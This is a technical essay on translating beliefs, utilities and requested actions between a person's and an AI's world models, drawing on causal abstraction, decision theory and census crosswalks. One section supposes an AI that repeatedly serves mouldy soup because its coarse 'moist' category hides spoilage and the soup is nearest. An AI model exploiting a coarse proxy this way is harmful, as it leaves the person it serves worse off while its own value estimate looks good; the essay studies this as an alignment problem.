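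The category theorist who reviewed this work in 2022 argued that the right class of morphisms is still unsettled. Armstrong had listed several conditions of varying strictness for relations between models, but the reviewer thought that none of them captured the relationships that matter. One difficulty arises when an agent learns from evidence. An agent that learns that the freezer is empty discards every world in which the freezer contains something, and those worlds have no counterparts in the new model. The reviewer also saw a tension within the definition when the two models are compatible. A relation either holds or doesn't hold between two worlds, while the models assign graded probabilities, so the relation unsurprisingly doesn't determine the underlying distribution.

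For compatible models, the reviewer suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution as the morphism, whose marginals must be the two models' own distributions. Such a joint distribution is a coupling, and weights on L automatically supply one. This change removes the ambiguity about which coupling to use, but it does not settle how to treat models that disagree. The reviewer also warns that a joint distribution defined on only some sets of worlds may not determine the marginals.

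Storing couplings does not remove the false links that appear when someone chains two translations. In the freezer sensor example, with equal weights on the six items, an unfrozen item is spoiled with probability 1/2 and dry with probability 1/4. If we know only the two couplings with the sensor, we would naturally assume that spoilage and dryness are independent among unfrozen food. This gives "spoiled and dry" a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/12, but no item is both.

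### Translating a utility

To report to the person, the AI translates its beliefs into human states. To act for the person, it needs to translate the person's utilities into values for its own states. Let u(h) be the utility of human state h. The natural value for an AI state is the average utility of the low-level states that fall under it, weighted by their probabilities:

V(a) = E[u(f(l)) | g(l) = a] = the sum over h of P(h | a) u(h).

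Suppose good food has utility 10, frozen food 4 and spoiled food 0. With equal weights, "moist" has a value of 1/3 × 10 = 3.33, so the AI ranks it below "frozen". Now suppose the kitchen has more salad and less spoiled food, with weights of 0.2 for bread, 0.3 for salad, 0.05 each for soup and fruit, and 0.2 each for peas and stew. Moist food then has a total weight of 0.4, of which 0.3 is good food, so the value of "moist" is 0.3/0.4 × 10 = 7.5.

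| AI state | Value with equal weights | Value with more salad |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 10 | 10 |
| moist | 3.33 | 7.5 |
| frozen | 4 | 4 |

The ranking of "moist" and "frozen" has flipped, although the person's utilities, both abstraction maps and R are unchanged. It flips when P(good | moist) passes 0.4.

In this case, the change would at least show in the two agents' beliefs about their own states, because the person's probability for "good" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With mouldy bread in the kitchen, a change may not show even there. When half of the unfrozen food is good and half is dry, V(moist) is 20x and V(dry) is 10 − 20x. Whether the AI should prefer dry or moist food then depends entirely on x, which neither agent's beliefs about its own states can determine.

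The formula agrees with the translation of beliefs, which is one reason to accept it. Suppose the AI assigns probability q(a) to each of its states. It can translate q into beliefs about human states and then apply the person's utilities, or it can translate the utilities into V and average V using q. Both methods sum u(h) P(h | a) q(a) over all pairs of human and AI states, so they give the same expected utility. Lang and Forré describe a similar duality for features. When a matrix translates the AI's features into the person's, its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) translates the person's weights into weights on the AI's features.

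However, their translation is exact for every trajectory, while V is correct only on average. With equal weights, the AI values both salad and mouldy soup at 3.33, but the person values them at 10 and 0. Suppose the AI must serve either a random moist item or a frozen one. It will serve the frozen item, which has a utility of 4. If it could detect whether the moist item had gone off, it would serve that item only when it was good, for an average utility of 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6. The missing yes-or-no variable is therefore worth 2 units of utility per meal, which no choice of V can recover.

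Decision theorists will recognise the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true:

Des(p) = the sum over i of Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

For example, p could be "the food is moist", which is true if the food is moist and good or moist and spoiled. Jeffrey's theory includes a condition called Averaging, which implies that a proposition can't be better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them. In the six-item kitchen, V(moist) therefore lies between 0 and 10 whatever the weights, while V(dry) is always 10 and V(frozen) is always 4. Without knowing any weights, the AI can safely choose dry food over frozen food, but it can't rank moist food against frozen food.

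Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, face the same problem when they merge states to simplify a task. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of the rewards of the original states in it. The weights can be any probability distribution over those states. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) instead assumes that, for each action, all original states in a merged state have the same reward distribution, so the weights don't affect the merged reward. In the six-item kitchen, this assumption holds for "dry" and "frozen" but not for "moist", because the person cares about a distinction within that state.

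The second paper weights each original state by how often the agent's policy leads to it, so the weights depend on what the agent does. In the kitchen example, the weights also depend on the AI's actions if it can choose its own moist item instead of receiving a typical one, and V may then be badly wrong.

Perhaps we could avoid L altogether by assigning values to coarse events directly. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues for this approach using Jeffrey's theory, whose central theorem the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. An agent assigns expected utilities to events themselves, and the only requirement is that when an event splits into cases, its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. This doesn't require complete physical worlds, and events about chairs can be as basic as events about quarks. The paper criticises the view that a rational agent's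 utility must be a function of complete physical worlds, with each event's value derived from the worlds in it.

For the kitchen, this would mean working with events such as "good and moist" instead of individual items. This is appealing because people can judge an event much more easily than a whole universe, but the AI would still need a value for P(good | moist). A later review of the post makes a similar criticism, that the approach only hints at a solution to the ontology problem because it doesn't specify which language the propositions come from or how observations should change their desirability. The AI also may not be able to learn the probabilities by watching the person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can fit the same preferences in Bolker's theorem but differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

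### De Blanc's method without a shared system

De Blanc translates a utility function U from an agent's old model O₀ to its new model O₁ without a low-level system. The method looks for a stochastic map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average of U over that distribution. This has the same form as V, with φ in place of P(h | a).

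The method chooses φ by comparing how the models behave. Both are finite state models, in which an agent takes an action, moves to a hidden state and receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix B lists the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also introduces a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse of φ.

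The aim is for each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the new state into the old model with φ, apply the action there and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The old model's observations should also match after translation. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(B₁ ‖ B₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(B₀ ‖ B₁φ⁻¹),

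where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the approximation is perfect. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in front of each of the two translated observation matrices, but the accompanying text describes the comparison given here.)

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and improves them in small steps, found several local optima. The best result from ten runs maps the squares as follows.

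| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent therefore gives the new right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0, as we would hope. If it had wanted to stand on old square 3, it would give new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5.

De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor but less so in the middle, where new square 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and lands on each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36. The two maps also don't come from a single coupling, since φ sends new square 1 to old square 2 with a probability of 0 to three figures, while φ⁻¹ sends old square 2 to new square 1 with a probability of 0.014.

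De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and not computationally tractable for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same actions, observations and time steps. This is reasonable when one agent revises its model, since its body stays the same, but it is a serious obstacle for a person and an AI, who may have different senses and abilities. In the kitchen example, the AI has a moisture sensor and the person has a nose, so there are no shared observations for the method to compare.

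The method could fail even for two agents with identical bodies, because it matches states only by their behaviour. Suppose both models include a coin under a cup that nobody can ever lift, and the person wants the coin to be heads. Heads and tails lead to the same observations after every action, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. With the swapped map, the AI would want tails. People do care about facts that may never affect their observations, such as whether a distant friend is happy. Abstraction maps from a shared system avoid the swap, because the low-level states in which the coin is heads map to "heads" in both models.

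## Translating actions and change over time

So far, R relates human and AI states only at a single moment, but food spoils over time, and people ask for actions as well as descriptions. We can represent one night in the kitchen as a function T : L → L that sends each low-level state to the state it becomes by morning. If a human state and an AI state match in the evening, we want the states that follow them to match in the morning.

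They do match if each model can predict its own next state without the details it leaves out. For the human model, this means that some rule T_H on human states gives the right answer for every low-level state:

f(T(l)) = T_H(f(l)) for every l in L.

The AI model likewise needs a rule T_A with g(T(l)) = T_A(g(l)). If both rules exist and h matches a, then T_H(h) matches T_A(a).

The proof starts from the fact that h matches a, which means some low-level state l has f(l) = h and g(l) = a. By morning, l has become T(l), whose human state is T_H(h) and whose AI state is T_A(a). These two states share the low-level state T(l), so they match.

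The rule T_H exists exactly when any two states that f puts in the same human category in the evening also share a category the next morning, though it can be a different one.

### A night in the kitchen

We can try this on the seven-item kitchen. Suppose that all fresh food spoils overnight without drying out, and that nothing else changes. We add rotten salad to the list so that the salad has something to turn into. Rotten salad is spoiled and moist, like the soup, and adds no new pair to R.

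| Evening | Morning | Human state | AI state |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh bread | mouldy bread | good → spoiled | dry → dry |
| fresh salad | rotten salad | good → spoiled | moist → moist |
| any spoiled item | the same item | spoiled → spoiled | no change |
| any frozen item | the same item | frozen → frozen | frozen → frozen |

Both models are exact. The person's rule is that good food spoils and other food stays as it is, and the AI's rule is that moisture never changes. "Good" matches "dry" in the evening, and "spoiled" matches "dry" in the morning. The morning match depends on the mouldy bread. The six-item kitchen can't represent this night, because the fresh bread would turn into something outside L.

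Now suppose that salad rots overnight but bread keeps. The AI's rule still works, but the person's rule fails because "good" bread stays good while "good" salad spoils. Replacing the rule with a fixed probability doesn't help. If the kitchen starts with equal amounts of bread and salad and nobody eats anything, half the good food spoils on the first night and none on the second, because all the remaining good food is bread. The right probability depends on how long the food has been there, which the state "good" doesn't record.

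In this case, the AI happens to track the detail that the person is missing. Good food that is moist will spoil and good food that is dry will keep, so the two models together predict what the human model alone cannot. An AI can therefore be useful to a person because its categories differ from theirs. This isn't guaranteed, since the combined model would also fail if the only foods that rotted overnight were salads with dressing.

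Random changes also make translation harder. Suppose that all good food has an even chance of spoiling overnight and all moist food has an even chance of drying out. The person's model gives the right odds of spoiling, and the AI's model gives the right odds of drying out, but we can't tell from either model whether the salads that dry out are the ones that stay good. This is the coupling problem again, for changes instead of states, and we can solve it only by using L.

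### Actions as interventions

Some actions fully specify their low-level effect. For example, "Leave this item out overnight" is a function from L to L, so the test above applies to it directly. Most requests are vaguer, such as "Bring me something good", which specifies a human state but not which item to bring. A realisation of an action described only in coarse terms is a particular low-level state or change that carries it out. In this example, bringing either the bread or the salad would be a realisation.

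Researchers usually study this problem with structural causal models. Such a model uses an equation for each variable to compute it from other variables and outside factors, and it assigns a probability distribution to the outside factors. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on with probability 1/2, daylight comes in with probability 1/2, and the room is light if any of the three provides light. The room is therefore light with probability 7/8. Removing both bulbs lowers this to 1/2.

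Intervening is different from observing. Someone who sees that the room is dark can infer that both bulbs are off, but an intervention that sets the room to dark leaves the bulbs as they were. One intervention in the model can also stand for several physical actions. For example, setting a bulb to "off" can stand for flipping the switch or taking the bulb out.

### When a coarse causal model is faithful

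Rubenstein and colleagues define when a coarse causal model gives the same predictions as a detailed one. Their definition uses a function τ from detailed states to coarse states, like f or g, and a second function ω from detailed interventions to coarse interventions. If P is the distribution in the detailed model and Q is the distribution in the coarse model, the requirement is

τ(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i))

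for every allowed detailed intervention i. Here τ(P) is the distribution over coarse states that results from applying τ to detailed states drawn from P. The equation puts the earlier definition of causal abstraction in terms of probabilities.

Every coarse intervention must also have at least one realisation, and ω must respect the order in which interventions build on each other. For example, suppose a coarse model tracks only the total water in two jars, and the first jar holds one litre unless emptied. Emptying the second jar sets the total to one litre. Emptying the first jar as well sets the total to zero. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but the corresponding coarse interventions contradict each other because they set the total to different values.

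Beckers and Halpern (2019) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too permissive. If the probability distributions put all their weight on one situation, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other. The freedom to choose ω is also a problem. Consider one model in which X₁ causes X₂ and another in which the two variables are independent. Suppose the only allowed interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. With a suitable ω, each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link.

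They solve this by deriving ω from τ. A detailed intervention leaves some set of detailed states possible, and τ maps these to a set of coarse states. If some coarse intervention would leave exactly that set of coarse states possible, the detailed intervention is a realisation of that intervention. Otherwise, it has no coarse counterpart.

Both definitions imply that low-level values can share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects, at the level of detail the coarse model represents. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. It is close to the condition in the kitchen example, where bread and salad could share the state "good" only if the same thing happened to both overnight.

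Some ordinary summaries, such as averages, satisfy this condition. Suppose several burners heat several pots and their effects add up. A result proved by Rubenstein and colleagues implies that the burners' average power has a well-defined effect on the pots' average temperature if each burner has the same total effect on the pots, however it divides its heat among them. If one burner heats the pots more than the others, the effect of raising the average power depends on which burner someone turns up.

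Another of their results helps when two models use different time scales. An AI might track the temperatures of two freezer compartments every minute, while a person thinks only about where they will settle. Suppose that each minute the first temperature becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + E₁, where E₁ is a constant outside influence. When the temperatures settle, they satisfy y₁ = 0.5y₁ + 0.25y₂ + E₁, which simplifies to y₁ = 0.5y₂ + 2E₁. This is an equation in the person's model, and τ maps each complete temperature history to its limit. The result requires outside influences to stay constant, and it covers only actions that hold a variable fixed permanently. Keeping the top compartment at −18 degrees therefore translates properly. Opening the door for a minute doesn't change where the temperatures settle, so the person's model can't represent it, even if the brief warming melts the food.

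We could also choose the coarse categories so that they satisfy the condition. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states by their causal effects, which makes the groups well-defined causal variables. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that other researchers learned from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. Those researchers required an intervention on the coarse wind variable to have a well-defined effect, whichever detailed wind pattern implemented it. One of the model's coarse temperature states corresponded to El Niño, though the model's predictions were only approximate. This approach suits a scientist who is free to choose new categories, but it is less useful for an AI that has to serve a person who already has their own.

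### Following a request across the span

To translate a human action into an AI action, we list the low-level states in L that f maps to the requested human state, then apply g to each. In the six-item kitchen, this gives the following results.

| Request | Realisations | AI-level results |
|---|---|---|
| bring something good | fresh bread, fresh salad | dry, moist |
| bring something spoiled (for the compost) | mouldy soup, rotten fruit | moist |
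| bring something frozen | frozen peas, frozen stew | frozen |

"Bring something good" has two AI-level results, so no single AI action corresponds to it. "Bring something spoiled" has only one, but an AI that brings something moist may bring the salad, which isn't spoiled. A request must therefore have a single AI-level result, and every realisation of the AI's action must satisfy the request. Only "bring something frozen" meets both conditions.

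A request can also lead to a low-level change that matches no AI-level intervention. Suppose a shelf has three slots, and the AI's model records only how many hold moist food. If the person asks for a salad in the left slot, the count can then be 1, 2 or 3, depending on the other slots. "Set the count to n" is therefore wrong for every n, because the request doesn't determine the count. "Do nothing" is also wrong, because the request rules out a count of 0.

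Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters, in which the coarse model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Changing one person's vote corresponds to no intervention on the totals. They solve this by disallowing interventions on single voters.

In another of their examples, the detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since the velocity and height could be anything, so by their definition this intervention counts as doing nothing in the coarse model. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. They again fix this by restricting the allowed interventions, this time to those that set all three quantities at once.

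Some actions in a coarse model cannot be carried out on their own. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels and a coarse model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No action on the pixels can set one count and leave the other free. A person who treats two overlapping quantities as independent may make requests that nobody can carry out.

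Whether an action translates depends on which other actions the models allow. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples would no longer be exact if they allowed more interventions. An AI that gains a new tool may therefore need a new translation, even if its world model and the person's stay the same.

### Ambiguous manipulations

In medicine, an action with several coarse results has already caused confusion. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, higher total cholesterol raised the risk in some experiments and lowered it in others. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart.

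In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines work through a version with invented numbers, in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets total cholesterol to "medium" may produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.8. The overall risk in their population is about 0.48, given that HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is independently high in 40%, so the same coarse action can lower or raise the risk. If an AI's model tracks only LDL, the action also has two possible results in that model, because one way of carrying it out sets LDL to low and the other sets it to high.

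Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer someone who asks what setting total cholesterol to medium would do. We could report the whole range of effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, reply that we can't tell, or pick one of the possible answers. They call the last option misleading, and a randomised trial would produce that kind of answer. A trial of a drug that raises HDL might find a risk of 0.1, and the data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could give 0.8. Randomising patients controls for differences between them but doesn't vary how the drug changes the total.

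How ambiguous an action is also depends on the outcome being predicted. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.3 however the doctor does it. But a different disease depends only on HDL, and its probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. For that disease, the doctor's action is as ambiguous as before. So a translation of an action may be good enough to predict one outcome but not another.

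Economists have the same problem with totals such as years of education. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue that any causal claim about a total assumes a distribution over the ways of changing its parts, even if nobody states it. In one of their simulations, a total has two parts. Adding one unit to the total raises the outcome by 1 if the unit goes into the first part and by 2 if it goes into the second. If the first part rises by two units while the second falls by one, the total still rises by one unit, but the outcome doesn't change.

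The choice of realisation doesn't matter if each part's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. For education, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school, which few people would believe.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation between coarse variables can depend on which actions are available. Suppose, for example, that X₁ affects Y₁, Y₂ affects X₂, and the coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average affects the Y average and not the reverse, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. A person and an AI with different abilities could therefore disagree about what causes what without either being mistaken.

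### Reading a coarse action as a distribution

Spirtes and Scheines's option of using prior probabilities has become a standard way to handle ambiguous actions. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) treats a coarse intervention as an average over a set of detailed ones. Beckers and colleagues introduce an "intervention distribution", which gives the probability of each detailed intervention given the coarse one. In its experiments, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) carries out each coarse intervention by sampling from the detailed states that map to it.

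Xia and Bareinboim build this idea into the coarse model and call the result a projected abstraction. Their running example has two insurance companies and three plans. Each company has its own mix of plans, and the plan determines the chance that the insurer approves a claim.

| Plan | Price | Chance of approval | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
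| 2 | cheap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | expensive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, and wants to know how choosing a cheap plan affects approval. Plans 1 and 2 are both cheap but have very different effects, so the abstract invariance condition fails. In a projected abstraction, "choose a cheap plan" means choosing randomly between plans 1 and 2, with probabilities that match how often the company offers each.

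At company 1, a cheap plan is plan 1 with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, the proportions are reversed, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If 70% of customers use company 1, the overall chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596.

Xia and Bareinboim add a hidden variable to the coarse model that records which cheap plan the customer has. Its distribution depends on the company, so the coarse model needs a new causal link from the company to approval. The detailed model has no such link, because the company affects approval only through the plan.

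They used images to test how important such links are. A digit determined a coloured image, the image determined a colour label, and the coarse model recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network with the extra link made smaller errors as it received more data, while a network without it never learned the right answer.

Xia and Bareinboim also explain why they reject some other ways of choosing the distribution:

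- Taking the lowest or highest possible figure is too extreme to be what most people mean by the question.
- Using the plan that the customer would have had anyway gives no answer for customers who would have had the expensive plan. It also depends on facts that researchers can rarely observe after an intervention.
- Using each plan's share among all customers ignores the company. If the companies have equally many customers, plans 1 and 2 are equally common overall, and the chance of approval comes out at 0.5 for both companies.

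Their preferred choice seems sensible for predicting what will happen to a typical customer. It still relies on past frequencies, and Tsao and colleagues warn against using these carelessly. If we only look at cases where a total already had the desired value, we may mistake a shared cause for an effect. The insurance calculation avoids this error because it uses the effect of assigning each plan and takes only the proportions from past data. But the method has no proportions to use if the past data contain no examples of the action, as when a company has never offered a cheap plan.

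### When an agent picks the realisation

The average is also unreliable if an agent with its own reasons chooses the realisation. Suppose company 1 notices that customers who ask for a cheap plan never check which one they get. If plan 2 costs the company less, the company can sell it to all of them, and the chance of approval falls from 0.74 to 0.1. The figure of 0.74 was correct only for the company's old habits, which changed once it could profit from the vagueness of the request.

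An AI can cause the same problem without any bad intent. Suppose the bread has run out in the version of the six-item kitchen with more salad, where three quarters of the moist food is good. By the utility formula of the previous section, "moist" has a value of 7.5 and "frozen" has a value of 4, so the AI decides to produce something moist. Its model treats soup and salad as the same state, so it chooses the mouldy soup, which takes less effort to fetch because it is on the nearest shelf. The AI does this at every meal, and the person gets a utility of 0 each time instead of the expected 7.5.

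In general, let s(l | a) be the probability that the AI uses the low-level state l when it decides to produce the AI state a. The person's actual expected utility is

the sum over l of s(l | a) u(f(l)),

which can be anywhere between the utilities of the worst and best low-level states under a. The formula for V uses the frequencies in the kitchen in place of s. This gives the right value if the AI picks a moist item in a way that has nothing to do with whether it is spoiled. The AI's ignorance of spoilage doesn't ensure this, because something the AI does care about, such as distance, may be correlated with spoilage.

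Beckers and colleagues discuss a milder version of this worry. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest to get the right average. They point out that we often know enough about the mechanism to rule this out, for instance that the heater has a fan that circulates the air. This is a good reason to trust an average when the mechanism is a heater, but a much weaker one when an AI searches through many ways to reach the target, since the search may find arrangements that a fan would almost never produce.

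Beckers and colleagues also define a worst-case error, the largest error over all the detailed interventions the model allows. They turn to the intervention distribution partly because the worst case gives so much weight to rare situations. But when an agent chooses the realisation, it may choose a naturally rare situation every time, so the worst case deserves more attention.

We could have the AI value each of its states by the worst outcome that falls under it. In the six-item kitchen, "moist" then has a value of 0 and "frozen" has a value of 4, so the AI serves frozen food when there is no bread. This is safe but can be very restrictive. Once the kitchen contains mouldy bread, "dry" also has a value of 0, and the AI serves frozen peas or stew at every meal, however much fresh food there is.

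A less restrictive option is to specify how the AI should choose. If it must pick a moist item at random, the chance of a good meal again matches the proportion of good items among the moist ones in the kitchen, which is three quarters. The AI can do this without detecting spoilage, as long as it can tell the items apart by their positions. This works for a shelf of food, but it is hard to see what a random choice would mean for a request such as "cure this disease", where nobody can list the realisations.

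The person could instead keep a record of which meals turned out to be spoiled, and the AI could use this record to estimate the value of "moist". The estimate would reflect the AI's actual habits. It would also go out of date whenever those habits changed, for example if someone moved the soup.

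## Whether the choice of low-level description matters

The kitchen examples all started from a short list of food items, but a grocer or a chemist would describe the same kitchen differently. Whether this changes the correspondence depends on how the descriptions differ. Someone can add detail to the states already in L, add new states, give the same states new weights, or switch to a description that cuts across the old one. Adding detail is harmless if the old description already determined the states of both models, but each of the other changes can alter the translation.

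### Adding detail

Suppose a more detailed description L′ splits each item into several versions. For example, it might divide fresh salad into lettuce, tomato and cucumber salads. Let p : L′ → L send each version to the item it came from. We need p to reach every item in L, since a description that left out all the salads would lose the pair (good, moist). We also need each version to keep the labels of its item:

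f′(l′) = f(p(l′)) and g′(l′) = g(p(l′)) for every l′ in L′.

Mathematicians say that f′ and g′ factor through p. Under these conditions, L′ and L produce the same correspondence R.

To prove this, take any pair that L′ produces. It comes from some version l′, and the item p(l′) produces the same pair, so the pair is in R. Conversely, any pair in R comes from some item l. Since p reaches every item, l has at least one version, and that version produces the same pair.

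So the chemist can record every molecule in the six-item kitchen and still get the same four pairs. But the condition on labels can easily fail. Suppose the chemist splits "fresh bread" into loaves with and without mould inside. If f′ labels the mouldy loaves as spoiled, although f labelled all fresh bread as good, the pair (spoiled, dry) appears. The original description was too coarse to determine whether a loaf was spoiled. Extra detail can matter a great deal until L determines both the human state and the AI state, after which it makes no difference.

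The coupling C also stays the same if the weights of each item's versions add up to the weight of that item, because each box in the table of pairs then has the same total as before.

This condition is easy to break by accident. With equal weights on the six items, P(good | moist) was 1/3. If we split the salad into three items and then give all eight items equal weight, three of the five moist items are good, so the probability rises to 3/5 even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

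Halpern and Koller study this problem in general in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. One of their examples uses maximum entropy, a method that picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits the available information. If we know nothing about an object, the method gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful. If we instead define "colourful" as red, blue or green, and treat each colour as a separate yes-or-no property, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour. In another example, we know only that half of all birds fly. The probability that something is a bird is then 1/2 if the description also distinguishes flying non-birds from non-flying non-birds, and 2/3 if it doesn't.

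Halpern and Koller prove that if a method's answers never depend on the representation, and it is given only information about what is certain, it can conclude essentially only what follows logically. R is information of this kind, since it only specifies which pairs are impossible. So we can't get a figure such as 1/3 from R by a rule that doesn't depend on the representation, and the weights have to come from evidence about the kitchen.

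### Adding possibilities

Suppose L′ keeps every state in L, with the same labels, and adds new ones. Every old state still produces its pair, so the new states can add pairs to R but never remove any. Including mouldy bread, for example, added the pair (spoiled, dry), so the rule that dry means good was no longer exact.

Adding possibilities can therefore overturn some conclusions but not others. If R shows that good food can be moist, no new possibility will change that. But a rule that dry food is always good holds only if no possible food is dry and not good, and someone may later think of one. Similarly, if R already relates one AI state to two human states, adding possibilities can't make R a function from AI states to human states.

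Adding a rare state has less effect when the low-level states are weighted by probability. If mouldy bread has a weight of 0.001 and the six original items share the rest equally, dry food is still good with probability 0.994. In general, if the new states have a total weight of ε and the old weights shrink in proportion, no event's probability changes by more than ε. Conditional probabilities can change much more when the AI state is rare. If fresh bread were as rare as mouldy bread, dry food would be good with probability only 0.5.

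If we include everything that could conceivably happen, most of the boxes will fill up and we will learn very little from R. A shorter list of possibilities gives a more precise translation, but something outside the list may happen.

Some new possibilities don't fit one of the models at all. *Extending List's Levels* (Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, 2019), a philosophy paper about levels of description, points out that the chemical facts about the atmosphere of Venus determine no interesting biological facts. It suggests leaving the map between the chemical and biological levels undefined in such cases, or adding an empty "null" state for the map to send them to.

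In the kitchen example, this choice affects the translation. Suppose someone leaves a brick on the counter. The brick is dry but is neither good nor spoiled food. If f is undefined for bricks, the brick adds no pair to R, so dry still means good and the AI may serve the brick. If f sends the brick to a null state, "not food", R gains the pair (not food, dry), and dry correctly stops meaning good. The null state therefore seems safer.

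The opposite problem is a coarse state that no low-level state falls under, such as a ghost being happy. Dewar and colleagues think a gap like this can be a reason either to restrict the higher-level theory or to allow more possibilities at the lower level. We could add ghosts to L so that "happy ghost" would have AI partners. That would tell the AI what the person means, but it wouldn't be evidence that ghosts exist.

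### Changing the weights

If we keep L and both maps but change how common each item is, the set of possible pairs stays the same as long as no item's probability changes to or from zero, because a pair is possible whenever at least one item in its box has positive probability. The translation rule P(h | a) usually does change, as it did when extra salad reversed the AI's ranking of moist and frozen food.

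This rule stays the same if the weights of all the items in an AI state change by the same factor. Suppose the kitchen starts with equal weights and then receives twice as much moist food, with the same mix of salad, soup and fruit. Every moist item's weight grows by the same factor, which cancels when we divide C(h, a) by P(a), so P(good | moist) is still 1/3. The reverse rule does change, since the probability that good food is moist rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI's states can therefore become more or less common without requiring a new translation into human terms, but a change in the mix within a state does require one.

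### ZIP codes and census tracts

American statisticians deal with this problem routinely. The postal service designs ZIP codes for efficient mail delivery, while the Census Bureau divides the country into small areas called tracts. The two systems overlap, but neither nests inside the other. To relate them, the US housing department (HUD) publishes "crosswalk" files based on the postal service's address records. Each address has one ZIP code and lies in one tract, so the addresses serve as L and the two systems form a span.

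For each overlapping ZIP code and tract, the files give the share of the ZIP code's addresses that lie in the tract. This is P(tract | ZIP code), with equal weight on every address counted. HUD calculates it separately for residential, business and other addresses, and for all addresses together.

*Crosswalking ZIP Codes to Census Geographies* (Din and Wilson, 2020) includes part of the file for New York City, listing some of the tracts for ZIP code 11694 in Queens. About a tenth of the ZIP code's addresses of each kind lie in tracts not listed.

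| Census tract | Share of residential addresses | Share of business addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 938 | 32.9% | 57.3% |
| 934.02 | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| 934.01 | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| 928 | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| 922 | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| 918 | 0.1% | 0% |

Suppose the city knows that 1,000 home inspections took place in this ZIP code but not in which tracts. Dividing them by the residential shares would place about 93 in tract 922. Dividing 1,000 shop inspections by the business shares would place only about 2 there. The difference comes entirely from the weights, since the boundaries are the same in both cases.

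Counting only businesses gives every home a weight of zero, so some pairs can disappear. Tract 918 contains a few of the ZIP code's homes but none of its businesses, so it drops out of the business version. The choice of weights can even determine whether the translation is a function. Din and Wilson note that all the businesses in ZIP code 11208 are in Brooklyn, while its homes are split between Brooklyn and Queens, so the ZIP code determines the borough only when homes aren't counted.

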